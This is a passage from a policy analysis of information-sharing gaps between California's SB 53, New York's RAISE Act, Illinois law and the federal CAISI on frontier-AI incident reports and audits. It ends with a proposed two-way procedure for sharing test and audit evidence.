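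Illinois's sharing clause has the same gap, but New York's is much broader. Section 1422(5) of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate text, lets the state's office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". New York could therefore send a summary to CAISI or California, though California has no clear power to share its own summaries with New York.

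States may not be able to share even incident reports freely. "Appropriate state agencies" in SB 53 probably means California's own agencies, so the clause probably does not allow California to send reports to New York.

Sharing documents between governments also risks disclosure under public-records laws. The three states' exemptions for incident reports also cover internal-use summaries, and Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the agency or the attorney general. New York exempts any report that its office sends to another government, but the exemption protects only New York's copy, so a journalist could request the other copy from the government that received it.

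California's exemption covers internal-use reports made under SB 53, so it might not cover a summary that New York received under the RAISE Act and passed on. The RAISE Act's exemption has a drafting error. It refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably correct this, but the legislature should fix it first.

Federal agencies can withhold confidential commercial information under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that sends CAISI an unredacted audit should therefore get that assurance in writing.

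Both federal texts would also have allowed information to pass from the federal government to the states, but only to attorneys general who opted in. The New York office and the California emergency-services office, which receive the state reports, are not attorneys general. Under the July bill, developers would have sent participating attorneys general redacted copies of the licensed assessments. Another clause would have let them receive the assessment reports, but it did not specify whether those would be redacted. The Under Secretary could have reviewed any redaction that a state attorney general thought was too broad.

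### A proposal for a two-way procedure

The following procedure is a proposal that no government has adopted. Each government would recognize evidence produced for the other while continuing to apply its own law. The drug regulators described earlier similarly use one another's inspection reports but still make their own decisions.

1. CAISI and the three state agencies agree on a cover sheet for tests and audits. It identifies the model version, the safeguards in use, the date, the methods, the number of attempts, the risk threshold and any limits on access.
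2. The developer sends the evidence to each government that needs it and consents in writing to their discussing it. It marks its trade secrets, and each government confirms in advance which exemption protects them.
3. If a result is classified, the federal agency provides an unclassified statement of which version it tested, for which danger, and whether the model crossed the threshold. A state can treat this as supporting evidence but should not rely on it alone.
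4. The receiving agency has 30 days to accept the evidence, ask for a supplement or reject it with written reasons.
5. The developer tells every recipient within seven days if it changes the model or its safeguards in a way that could affect the result. The tester or auditor does the same if it learns something that undermines its finding. Otherwise the evidence expires after six months.

Suppose CAISI tests a model for help with biological weapons on March 1, 2028, and the developer releases it in April. In June, an auditor uses CAISI's result in the developer's Illinois audit, after checking that the released version is the one CAISI tested. On July 10, the developer connects the model to software that plans laboratory experiments. The developer must warn CAISI and the states by July 17, and none of them should then rely on the March result for the upgraded system. The June audit would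 remain valid evidence of whether the developer had followed its framework up to the time of the audit.

The developer would also give CAISI the unredacted Illinois audit, and CAISI could use the auditor's findings on internal controls instead of interviewing the same staff again. If CAISI wanted to know whether the precautions were adequate, it would have to ask for a supplement, because the Illinois auditor does not have to answer that question.

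Most of this could begin without new legislation, because the developer itself would send the evidence. A developer that refused would go through each government's process separately. The agencies would need to find the staff, which could be difficult for New York's new office.

Legislatures could make the procedure safer by exempting evidence from public-records requests when it comes from another government. California and Illinois could add internal-use summaries to their sharing clauses. Congress should avoid repeating the June draft's ban on regulatory use of information given to CAISI, or at least exempt evidence that a developer has agreed to share with a state. Otherwise, a state might learn from a federal test that a developer had ignored its own framework but be unable to act on the result.
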